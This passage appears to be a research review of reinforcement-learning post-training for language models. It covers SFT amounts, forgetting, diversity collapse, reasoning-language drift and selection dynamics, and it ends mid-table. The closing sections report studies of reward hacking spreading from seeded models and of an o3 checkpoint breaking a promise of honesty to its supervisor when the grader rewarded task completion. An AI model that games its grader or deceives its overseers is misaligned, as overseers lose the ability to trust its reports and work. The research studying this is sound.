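Having too few correct answers was not the main cause of the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems. The team stored correct answers and reused them so that every group of eight contained exactly one for both kinds of problem, but the gap remained. Increasing the group to 64 answers or fine-tuning on correct solutions from another model didn't close it either.

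The KL penalty and clipping did not make these problems unlearnable. Correct answers to unlearnable problems were about as probable under the reference policy as correct answers to other problems, and clipping affected them at about the same rate. Removing the KL penalty or raising the upper clipping limit left the training curves almost unchanged. For these problems, then, loosening these constraints lets the policy change more but doesn't give it a better training signal.

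Chen and colleagues instead blame how the starting model represents the problems. They computed the weight update that each problem's correct answers would produce and measured how similar the updates' directions were. Updates from easy problems pointed in similar directions, so learning one helps with others. Updates from unlearnable problems had little in common with each other or with updates from other problems. The model's written reasoning on unlearnable problems was also worse. In one example, it found the correct volume of a solid by treating it as a square with impossible corners and then multiplying by an arbitrary fraction. Rewarding that answer reinforces reasoning that was right only by coincidence and wouldn't work again.

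New data helped little. The team had GPT-5 write similar problems and break the originals into simpler parts. The model learned the simpler parts easily but still made little progress on the originals. Training for much longer raised the success rate on some unlearnable problems, but performance on new problems fell, which suggests memorisation.

The experiments provide stronger evidence against several other explanations than for the proposed one. Unusual updates and poor reasoning could both be signs that a problem is too hard for a small model. Mid-training (further large-scale training on selected data before reinforcement learning) made the updates for hard problems more similar to the rest, but the team did not test whether those problems became learnable.

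### How much supervised fine-tuning to do first

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, but most developers use SFT first. SFT helps most when the starting model rarely earns a reward. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to choose software tools over several turns. Without SFT on that task, the reward fell to nearly zero and stayed there, but with it the reward rose steadily. For simple mathematics, SFT may be unnecessary. Bansal and colleagues got about the same pass@1 on GSM8K with or without it from a model pre-trained on 10 billion tokens. On harder problems, direct reinforcement learning caught up with SFT only after they added 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the pre-training data. A model four times as large gained no more from reinforcement learning.

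Developers who use SFT often start RL from the model with the best score, but models with the same score can gain different amounts from RL. Suppose two SFT models both have a pass@1 of 30% on the training problems. The first always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has a 50% chance of solving each of 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With GRPO and eight answers per problem, the first model learns nothing, because the answers in every group are all right or all wrong. On each problem the second model can solve, it gets a mix of right and wrong answers more than 99% of the time, so its pass@1 could approach 60%.

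Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues tested how well measurements after SFT predict the final result in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025). They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using over a million GPU hours, and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics tests. In one set of runs that varied the amount of SFT for Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. The next table gives rank correlations, which equal 1 when a measurement ranks the models in the same order as their final scores.

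| Measurement after SFT | Llama3-8B, different amounts of SFT | Mistral-NeMo-12B, different amounts of SFT | Llama3-8B, different SFT data | Mistral-NeMo-12B, different SFT data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Loss on held-out SFT examples | 0.94 | 0.90 | Not comparable | Not comparable |

A better SFT score tends to mean a better final model, but pass@64 is a much better predictor. Pass@64 was less reliable for predicting exact scores when the amount of SFT for Mistral varied. Held-out loss is a useful predictor only when all the models were trained on the same kind of examples.

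Repetition and easy data caused many of the misleading SFT scores. Mistral's SFT score kept rising for four passes through the same data, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two passes. Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score quickly but led to a worse final model than training on a random selection. For Qwen3-4B-Base, SFT greatly improved the score before reinforcement learning but left the final score unchanged or lower.

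In smaller studies on other tasks, the best amount of SFT is also usually somewhere between none and the most tested. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), RL worked well on a 30-billion-parameter model after 8 passes of SFT but eventually collapsed when the model had been given 1 or 16, even though pass@1 was higher after 16 passes than after 8. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), models that look for security flaws did much worse without SFT, but five passes led to a final score 9.1% lower than three did. The best amount varies by task. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), agents navigating simulated screens reached the highest reward after only one pass.

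These papers mostly attribute the decline to a loss of variety, since a model that gives nearly the same answer every time leaves reinforcement learning little to choose between. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes checking for this by measuring the entropy of the model's outputs before training begins. When the SFT model also serves as the reference policy, a KL penalty tends to preserve any narrowness that SFT introduced.

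## Before-and-after measurements: forgetting, diversity and readable reasoning

Researchers test the model before and after training for changes the reward didn't measure, because a rising score on the training task doesn't show what the model lost. Reinforcement learning with a verifier usually causes little forgetting of old skills, even without a KL penalty. Loss of variety is common and can be severe in long runs. There is less evidence that training makes written reasoning unreadable, and the best-known theoretical argument for it proves less than it seems to.

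### Old skills

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. GRPO used a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering skills such as general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Because one badly tuned run could mislead, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and the benchmarks. As scores on the new task rose, benchmark scores barely changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most sharply when the training task was mathematics, where the SFT model imitated solutions written by DeepSeek R1.

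The team looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting for both methods. The best predictor was the reversed divergence, KL(π₀ || π), averaged over prompts from the new task, where π₀ is the starting model. Developers can compute it without listing every old skill that training might damage.

The closest fit comes from a small image experiment. A three-layer network learned to label handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so many different policies were perfectly accurate. A quadratic curve in KL(π₀ || π) predicted how much the network forgot about clothing with an R² of 0.96, and SFT and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve. The more usual KL(π || π₀) fit almost as well, at 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached only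 0.34 to 0.58. The fit for the language models was looser, at 0.71, which the team attributes to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy.

### Why the model's own answers keep it close

Suppose the starting network sees a 4 and gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.2. Reinforcement learning samples one of these labels, finds that it is correct, and has no reason to prefer it to the others. But SFT needs a specific label to imitate. In one of the team's versions, every even digit had the label 0. If SFT moves the probability of 0 to 0.96 and leaves 0.01 for each of the other four, then:

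KL(π₀ || π) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.96) + 0.8 ln(0.2/0.01) ≈ 2.08 nats

The network has moved 2.08 nats without becoming more accurate.

Training on the model's own samples can only reweight answers that the model already gives. Each update moves the policy towards a version of itself with the wrong answers filtered out, which is the closest policy that is never wrong. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating these updates leads to the accurate policy with the smallest KL(π || π₀), even without a KL penalty in the objective.

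The proof assumes that the policies form a mathematically convenient family, which neural networks generally don't. It also assumes that each update moves almost all the way to its target. Real updates are small gradient steps, which tend to favour whichever correct answer is already more common. The theorem explains a tendency to stay close to the starting policy but doesn't predict exactly where training ends.

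Two experiments support the explanation. On the chemistry questions, a model trained only on its own correct answers forgot about as little as one trained with GRPO. A model trained with SimPO, which uses both right and wrong answers from other sources, forgot about as much as one trained with SFT. So the protection comes from sampling the current model, and learning from mistakes isn't necessary. In the digit task, the team also calculated the accurate labelling closest to the starting network's outputs and used it for SFT. The resulting network forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning.

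### How far the distance rule holds

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their SFT data came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the training task and the average drop on other tasks, which included mathematics and safety tests. A negative drop is a small improvement.

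| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
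| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Removing it hardly changed the trade-off, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. The penalty is therefore not the main reason models forget less with reinforcement learning, at least in runs that pass through the data twice.

Chen and colleagues also found that KL predicts forgetting less well than the digit experiment suggests. Across their smaller models, tasks and methods, the correlation between KL(π₀ || π) and the drop on other tasks was only 0.52. GRPO on Countdown moved Llama-3.2-1B by an estimated 70.6 nats with no drop on other tasks, while one SFT run on general knowledge moved Qwen2.5-1.5B by only 3.0 nats and led to a drop of 14.0 points. A KL value that is safe on one task therefore can't serve as a limit for another. Differences in response length may explain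 part of the weak correlation, since KL adds up over tokens.

In that SFT run, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on correct answers it had written before training began. As the model's weights change, these answers gradually stop matching what it would write. When the team generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit of new answers without sampling them at every step.

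Reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting. OpenAI saw some benchmark scores fall when it trained InstructGPT with a reward model. In a simulation with bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that even training on samples from the current model damaged the old behaviour when the new target was far from it.

Some measured forgetting may also be a change of style rather than a loss of ability. After SFT on Countdown, a number puzzle, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 in a chat test fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, while after GRPO it was 42.0%. Training on number puzzles is unlikely to erase everything a model needs for conversation. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a report on the LessWrong forum, offers a likelier explanation, which is that imitating another model forces an unfamiliar reasoning style on the student. A little training to restore the old style, on data unrelated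 to the tests, recovered most of the lost performance. But training can also change a model's internal representations. Shenfeld and colleagues compared these with the starting model's on random Wikipedia paragraphs and measured a similarity of 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

### When the instructions change

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could still do a task when its rules changed. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning with PPO. In a street navigation task described in text, the training examples used compass directions such as "north", while the test required relative ones such as "left". Per-step accuracy on the changed task was 80.8% before the second stage. It rose to 91.8% with PPO and fell to 1.3% with more SFT.

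An accuracy of 1.3% is lower than random guessing among a handful of turns would give. The SFT model probably kept answering with compass directions, which the new rules didn't allow, so the fall may not mean that it lost an ability it already had. The contrast was smaller in a card game where jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Accuracy rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with SFT.

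The results don't show that SFT always has this effect, since the training examples demonstrated only one set of rules. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap. Chu and colleagues also found that the initial SFT was necessary, because it stabilised the answer format enough for reinforcement learning to work.

### Using an earlier checkpoint to repair a model

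A frozen copy of an earlier model can also help after further training has weakened a model's abilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) tests this on an assistant that needed to know a company's internal documents. The lab trained Qwen3-8B on the documents, which taught it the facts but weakened its ability to follow instructions. It then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher on general chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

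In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher computes the probability of each token in it. Training lowers the probability of tokens that are more probable under the student than under the teacher. This is a KL penalty without any reward, and the earlier checkpoint, which serves as the teacher, is the reference policy. The lab says that a program for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs only a one-line change to do this.

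| Model | Questions about company documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat data prevented most of the damage, and distillation recovered four of the remaining six points. The lab doesn't report distillation on the model that had fallen to 45%, so the table doesn't show whether distillation can repair severe damage. The loss here came from training on documents, and damage from reinforcement learning may be harder to repair if the reward depends on the new behaviour.

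SFT on the old model's answers didn't work as well. When the lab trained Qwen3-32B on its own samples, instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. This may be because each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates move the model a little and the remaining samples no longer match it. In distillation, the student keeps generating new answers while the teacher stays fixed, so training can correct such errors. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that success depends partly on whether the student and teacher reason in compatible ways, and an earlier checkpoint of the same model is a good candidate for the teacher.

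### Variety of answers

Researchers were concerned about lost variety before reasoning models appeared. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than SFT but produced less varied answers. The objective itself can favour a single answer. Yue and colleagues measured falls in pass@k that show a similar narrowing when verifiers provide the reward.

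Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study a more drastic failure, in which accuracy rises for a long time and then drops abruptly. They saw it on AIME 2026 in both a Qwen and a Phi model, with five training recipes. Two of the recipes penalized distance from a reference, one using KL divergence and the other the related Jensen–Shannon divergence. When they prompted the models for particular solution methods, distinct methods had become increasingly hard to elicit. This suggests that training had removed useful alternatives along with poor ones.

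The paper groups answers into strategies by how they affect each other during training. Two answers belong to the same strategy if raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other, and if both respond similarly to updates from other answers. On MATH-500, these groups largely matched the solution methods that another language model identified by reading the answers.

Their explanation has two parts. First, under certain assumptions about the learning rate and response length, training concentrates almost all probability on one strategy per problem. Second, useful accuracy requires a minimum number of strategies, so this concentration must eventually cause a collapse. The second part is less convincing, because a model that always used one reliable method would lack variety but still answer correctly. The lower bound on the number of strategies also contains an unspecified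 constant, so it doesn't show how many a model needs.

Huang and colleagues also argue that a KL penalty can't prevent the concentration when one strategy earns clearly more reward than the others. Suppose the reference policy uses two methods equally often, and they succeed 90% and 80% of the time. If the model can only choose between methods, and not between attempts within a method, the optimum at β = 0.01 favours the better method by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. But if the model can also tell good attempts from bad ones within each method, it can keep the successes of both, and the odds are only 9 to 8. The result therefore depends on how well the model can tell good attempts from bad ones.

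Their remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with four different methods for each problem. It measures how much the probability of each method's correct answers has grown since the start of training, and holds back any method that grows faster than the others. Because this growth is measured from the reference policy, Mesh Learning limits differences between the methods without opposing progress they all share. Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on AIME 2026 with Mesh Learning, compared with 43.3% for GRPO with or without a KL penalty. The prompts alone gave no improvement over GRPO. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, but Mesh Learning also helped on other tests and with other models.

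The proposed warning signal is less useful so far. It compares the gradients of a batch's answers. For 16 answers, it equals 1 when the gradients point in unrelated directions and 16 when they all push the model in exactly the same way. With GRPO, the signal passed its alarm level of 1.013 early in training, well before its final surge and the fall in accuracy. It can show that strategies have begun to concentrate, but a developer can't yet use it to decide when to stop training.

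### Readable reasoning

Developers read a model's written reasoning to check how it reached an answer and to look for signs of misbehaviour. This becomes harder if training changes the language of that reasoning. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that GPT-6 Astra plans in its own algebraic shorthand when it solves puzzle games. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning.

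Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a formal account. They treat human language as a fixed but unknown distribution P over reasoning and answers, and define the language drift of a model π as the average over prompts of:

KL(P || π)

They prove three results about this quantity:

- A verifier that checks only final answers allows unlimited drift, because the reasoning can change in any way without lowering the reward.
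- SFT allows only a limited amount of drift, provided that its loss on a fixed data distribution never rises.
- Any limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach, so some model with more drift always earns more.

They conclude that developers may not be able to keep reasoning readable without giving up performance.

### What the theorems leave open

The first theorem covers every possible sequence of models whose reward never falls, without identifying which ones GRPO or PPO would produce. It therefore shows that a model can drift without losing reward, but not that training causes drift. The guarantee for SFT is also weaker than it sounds, because the limit is finite but can be enormous. A low average loss hardly restricts how a model treats text that is very rare in its training data.

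The first theorem also leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy π* gives every response at least e^(−1/β) times its reference probability, so its drift can exceed the reference policy's by at most 1/β. This limit is very loose for a typical small β, but the drift at the optimum is no longer unlimited.

A more serious gap in the third theorem is that all of the drift can be in the answers. Suppose people write sound reasoning for an arithmetic problem but get the final answer wrong 10% of the time, and a model writes exactly the same reasoning but makes fewer errors. Its drift is 0.14 nats if it is wrong 1% of the time and 1.06 nats if it is wrong once in a million attempts. The drift grows without limit as the errors disappear, even though the reasoning stays the same.

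Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can be entirely in the answers, but argue that this still counts. If a model wrote the usual faulty reasoning on a problem that people usually get wrong, then gave the right answer, it would be using the words with a different meaning. But if 1% of people solve the problem with a clear proof, the model could instead write proofs like theirs 99% of the time. Its drift would be about 4.5 nats, and its reasoning would be easier to follow than most people's.

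The definition can also miss unreadable text. A model that writes like people half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. KL(P || π) mainly measures how much ordinary human writing the model has stopped producing, so it is a poor measure of whether a person can follow the model's output.

### Experiments on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour, so it should appear on tasks the starting model can't already do. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, using either SFT on written solutions or DAPO with an answer checker, and ran five random seeds for each. To measure readability, they cut each model's reasoning off at different points and asked three small chat models to guess its final answer without seeing the question.

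The untrained models often kept writing new questions after answering the one they were given, so the second column of the table counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right. The last column compares the readability of models with similar accuracy, measured as the area between the two curves. A negative value means the reasoning was less readable after RLVR than after SFT.

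| Model | Accuracy before | After RLVR | After SFT | Readability, RLVR minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its gain under RLVR came from learning to stop after answering. Its reasoning was as readable as after SFT. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their reasoning was harder to follow. This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence comes from one dataset and three models, and the models differ in other ways besides how familiar the task was.

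The comparison also doesn't show how the models changed from the starting model. SFT taught the models to imitate clearly written solutions, so the gap could arise because SFT improved readability, RLVR reduced it, or both. Sullivan and Koller plan to test more datasets and haven't yet tested their claim that limiting drift lowers reward.

### Keeping reasoning close to the starting model

Jiao and colleagues tested something close to that claim. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics and measured how well the frozen starting model could predict the trained model's reasoning. In their tandem method, the two models write each answer together during training, with a coin flip deciding which one writes each token. Only the trained model's tokens contribute to the update. If the starting model can't continue the reasoning, the answer tends to fail and earn no reward.

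The table shows pass@4 when the trained model works alone and when the two models alternate reasoning steps. The last column shows the average surprisal per token under the starting model, where lower values mean more predictable text.

| Training | pass@4 alone | pass@4 alternating | Surprise (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 55.6% | 52.4% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, step 120 | 53.1% | 50.6% | 0.114 |
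| GRPO with β = 0.001 | 55.2% | 52.1% | 0.131 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 50.2% | 49.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem, step 120 | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.118 |

The weak KL penalty had no measurable effect. The strong one made the reasoning as predictable as stopping GRPO at step 120 did, with no better accuracy. This resembles Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping. Tandem training gave a better trade-off, although the standard errors of about two points are too large to rank the methods by accuracy alone.

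The drift was mild in every run. A surprise of 0.129 nats means the starting model typically gave each token a probability of about 88%. Much of what GRPO added was formatting, such as headings and bold labels. Predictable text is also not necessarily understandable to people. The experiment shows that developers can reduce a small drift with little downside, but it doesn't show that they could do the same for a frontier model with a private shorthand.

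Rewarding readable language directly can also work. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which a small model trained only for accuracy stopped reasoning in the requested language. Adding a reward for using that language fixed the problem without lowering accuracy. DeepSeek found some loss of performance from a similar reward, so the size of the loss seems to vary.

### Does language drift contradict *RL's Razor*?

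The two papers' findings can both be true. Shenfeld and colleagues find that reinforcement learning tends to reach a successful policy close to the starting model, while Sullivan and Koller's first theorem shows that the reward itself sets no limit on how far a policy can drift. If a task has a solution near the starting model, training will probably find it and the language will change little, as in Qwen's case. If every solution is far away, even the nearest one may involve a large change.

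Sullivan and Koller had models trained with different random seeds read each other's reasoning. The Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR understood each other less well than those trained with SFT, which suggests that each run had developed its own way of writing. If the task required one particular new way of writing, the runs should have become more alike. The result is in tension with the idealised theorem in *RL's Razor*, which predicts that a given starting model and task lead to a single end point.

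Much of the drift may therefore be accidental. When a sampled answer is correct, the update reinforces every token in it, including odd phrases that didn't contribute to the success. Such phrases can accumulate differently in each run, especially when successes are rare. If the drift is accidental, changing how reasoning is sampled and rewarded during training could remove some of it without making the model less capable. But some of the strange language is probably useful. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing the illegible parts of models' reasoning considerably lowered their performance.

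## Tracking behaviours: what grows and shrinks from the starting model

To learn why some behaviours spread during training and others fade, researchers measure how often each one appears in the starting policy and track that rate through training. Testing only before and after training can show that a behaviour became more common, but not why. The usual explanation is selection, in which a behaviour grows if the starting model shows it often enough for training to sample it and if it earns more reward than the alternatives.

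### The selection equation

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this into a formula, which the company used while training Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Let p be the share of responses that show a behaviour. Let g be the average reward of those responses minus the average reward of the others, measured in standard deviations of the rewards within a group. Responses with the behaviour then score (1 − p)g above the group average, and the others score pg below it. Each kind of response pushes the policy towards itself in proportion to its frequency times its advantage:

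with the behaviour: κη × p × (1 − p)g

without it: −κη × (1 − p) × pg

Here κη is a single constant for the speed of learning. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the log-odds, L = log(p/(1 − p)), per update:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη g p(1 − p)

A behaviour grows if its g is positive and shrinks if it is negative. If g is near zero, the behaviour stays at its starting rate, much as the filter property leaves the odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged.

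Suppose a model uses headings in 60% of its responses, which doesn't affect the reward, and checks the result before answering in 1%, which raises the reward by half a standard deviation. If 2κη is 0.2, the log-odds of checking rise by 0.1 × p(1 − p) per update, while headings stay at 60%.

| Share of responses that check | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 2% | 514 |
| 5% | 833 |
| 10% | 949 |
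| 25% | 1,033 |
| 60% (overtakes headings) | 1,098 |
| 90% | 1,215 |

The rise from 1% to 2% takes nearly half of the time checking needs to overtake headings. After 300 updates, checking would appear in only 1.4% of responses, and a developer might conclude that nothing was happening. If checking started at 2%, it would overtake headings after 584 updates, while starting at 0.1% it would need about 10,100. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of pattern "rich-get-richer dynamics".

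The equation has no KL penalty, so checking would eventually approach 100%. With a penalty, growth stops at the optimal policy. If checking always added 0.5 to the raw reward and β were 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of checking by exp(0.5/0.1), or 148, and checking would settle at about 60%. The starting rate therefore affects how fast the behaviour grows much more than whether it grows.

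### How well the equation predicted Beam's training

Reflection AI trained two expert versions of Beam and later merged them. It applied the selection equation to the expert meant to be safe, accurate and helpful. The team measured p and g at the first step from a few dozen groups of scored responses, then fitted κη on one completed run and reused that value for the others.

They also used a related equation for the reward R itself:

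dR/dt = κη σ_R

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Reward rises quickly while responses to the same prompt differ in quality, and stops rising when they all score the same. Across 318 training runs, the equation's predicted gains for the separate parts of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. Predictions based only on the best reward the starting model could reach in k attempts correlated at 0.46. The equation therefore explains about 62% of the variation in actual gains, compared with about 21% for the predictions based on k attempts.

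The log-odds equation, with the same constant, predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The team used these predictions to design filters and reward changes to reduce formulaic structure and unnecessary formatting. They don't report how accurate the predictions were overall, so the evidence that the equation predicts misbehaviours is weaker than the evidence for its reward predictions.

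The two equations also give different predictions for rare behaviours. The first multiplies every push by the behaviour's frequency. The second follows if each response's log probability changes in proportion to its advantage, whatever its frequency. Under that rule, the log-odds of checking would rise by a constant κηg = 0.05 per update, and checking would overtake headings after 100 updates instead of 1,098. The correlation of 0.79 comes from the second equation, so it doesn't confirm the long, slow start in the table.

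### Where the starting rate alone misleads

Some developers have reported that most of a model's safety-relevant behaviours are already in place after SFT. Reflection AI agrees that the SFT model is informative, but found that the rate of a behaviour can change dramatically during reinforcement learning. The starting rate alone doesn't show whether a habit will grow or shrink, because that also depends on the reward function.

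The starting score can be misleading in the same way. When the team rewrote the reasoning in its SFT conversations to be shorter and less formulaic, the SFT model's score in an in-house comparison of chat responses didn't change, but it rose much faster during reinforcement learning with the same recipe.

A behaviour can also have an advantage on some prompts and a disadvantage on others. Reflection AI wanted Beam to decline factual questions when it didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. If the model would be right 30% of the time on a question, answering earns 0.3 on average, so declining has the advantage. If it would be right 80% of the time, answering earns 0.8 on average and has the advantage.

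The SFT model rarely declined to answer, so reinforcement learning had few refusals to reinforce. The team therefore added SFT examples, about two thirds of which declined while the rest answered correctly. They also chose training questions on which the model's sampled responses earned different rewards, since the model learns nothing from a group of responses with identical rewards. Confident errors then became less common, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed about the same. Of the test questions that the model declined at low reasoning effort, 41% became wrong answers at high effort before reinforcement learning, compared with 12% afterwards.

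### Growth from behaviour already present

*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a different wanted behaviour in a model that works with both images and text. When the model's first image is wrong, it can try to repair it. The training log records 16 attempts for each faulty image:

| Updates | Single attempts that succeed | Images repaired in at least one of 16 attempts |
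|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 22.7% | 77.6% |
| 51–100 | 31.4% | 77.8% |
| 101–200 | 31.5% | 83.3% |
| 201–500 | 60.5% | 94.6% |
| 501–1,000 | 70.1% | 97.1% |

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning concentrates the policy on repairs that the SFT model can already make. This fits most of the images, which had a successful repair at the start, but the share without one also fell, from 22% to 3%. The SFT model may have been able to repair some of the images that had no successful repair at the start, but only rarely, since 16 attempts would miss a repair with a 2% success rate about 72% of the time. The images also differed from one period to the next, so later ones may have been easier. Successes on some images may also have helped the model repair others.

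### How an update for one response moves others

When a model uses the same weights for different prompts, as Li and colleagues' small transformer does, rewarding one response also changes the answers to other prompts. The selection equation leaves this out because it treats each behaviour as if only its own reward mattered. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) writes the change in any context as a sum over the tokens in the training responses. Each token contributes its response's reward multiplied by a measure of how strongly the network links that token's context to the one where the change is measured.

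Part of this link comes from the final layer, which turns an internal summary of the text so far, called the feature vector φ, into a score for each possible next token. Suppose the model samples token v in context c and its response earns reward r. At learning rate η, this part of the update changes the score of v in another context c′ by:

η × r × (1 − π(v|c)) × φ(c)·φ(c′)

The last factor is the inner product of the two feature vectors, which is large when they point in similar directions. Tomihari found that they often do, with an average cosine similarity between different samples of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction. In Qwen, if the vectors have equal lengths, an update that raises a token's score by 0.10 in its own context would raise it by about 0.066 in a typical other context. The rest of the effect comes through the earlier layers, which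 can distinguish better between contexts.

Tomihari argues that this crude spreading makes the model more confident, because the tokens it samples are mostly ones it already prefers. In the experiments, the model's output did become less varied. But the argument only works if rewards differ, because if every response earned the same reward, the pushes would cancel on average. As a remedy, Tomihari proposes training the final layer alone before training the whole network, which made reinforcement learning faster.

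A behaviour can spread and become more common where nobody rewarded it. Some of Beam's tool-use tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information. After training on them, the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. Measuring g only on ordinary conversations could have missed this, because the reward for asking came from other tasks. Reflection AI reduced the habit by adding penalties for unnecessary content and for withholding an answer.

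A change in a behaviour's rate can therefore have several causes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The aim is to find which pressure favours a misaligned trait so that developers can change that pressure. A single value of g can't identify the pressure responsible, because g combines the reward for the behaviour itself with the reward for anything that tends to accompany it.

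### Starting models seeded with reward hacking

Khalifa and colleagues (2026) report a case in which reward hacking grew from a trace of contamination in the starting model.

Such a trace matters much more under the selection rule in which pushes depend on frequency. With the numbers from the earlier example, suppose contamination raises a hack's starting rate from 0.01% to 1%. Under that rule, the time to reach 60% falls from about 100,000 updates to 1,098, which could determine whether the hack appears at all during a normal run. Under the other rule, the time falls only from 192 updates to 100, and the hack takes over either way. Under both rules, the hack spreads only if the verifier rewards it, so fixing the verifier stops the spread at any starting rate.

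MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) also seeded the starting model, then trained it in production environments. It learned to hack the reward, and its misbehaviour spread beyond the tasks where hacking was rewarded. The selection equation for hacking can't explain this by itself, since nothing directly rewarded the wider misbehaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, suggest that the two are linked because the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly. Inoculation prompting narrows the gap between what the instructions ask for and what the grader rewards, but they describe it as only a partial remedy.

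### Does training make models seek reward?

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards determine what it does. The grader can be a reward model, a test or a monitor. A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because it behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

The method changes a model's beliefs and checks whether its behaviour changes too. It fine-tunes two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents about its graders and developers. One set describes a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences. If the copies' behaviour then differs in line with the grader's supposed preferences, the model is following the grader. Putting the same claims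 in the prompt would be less reliable, since a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

The team applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
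|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

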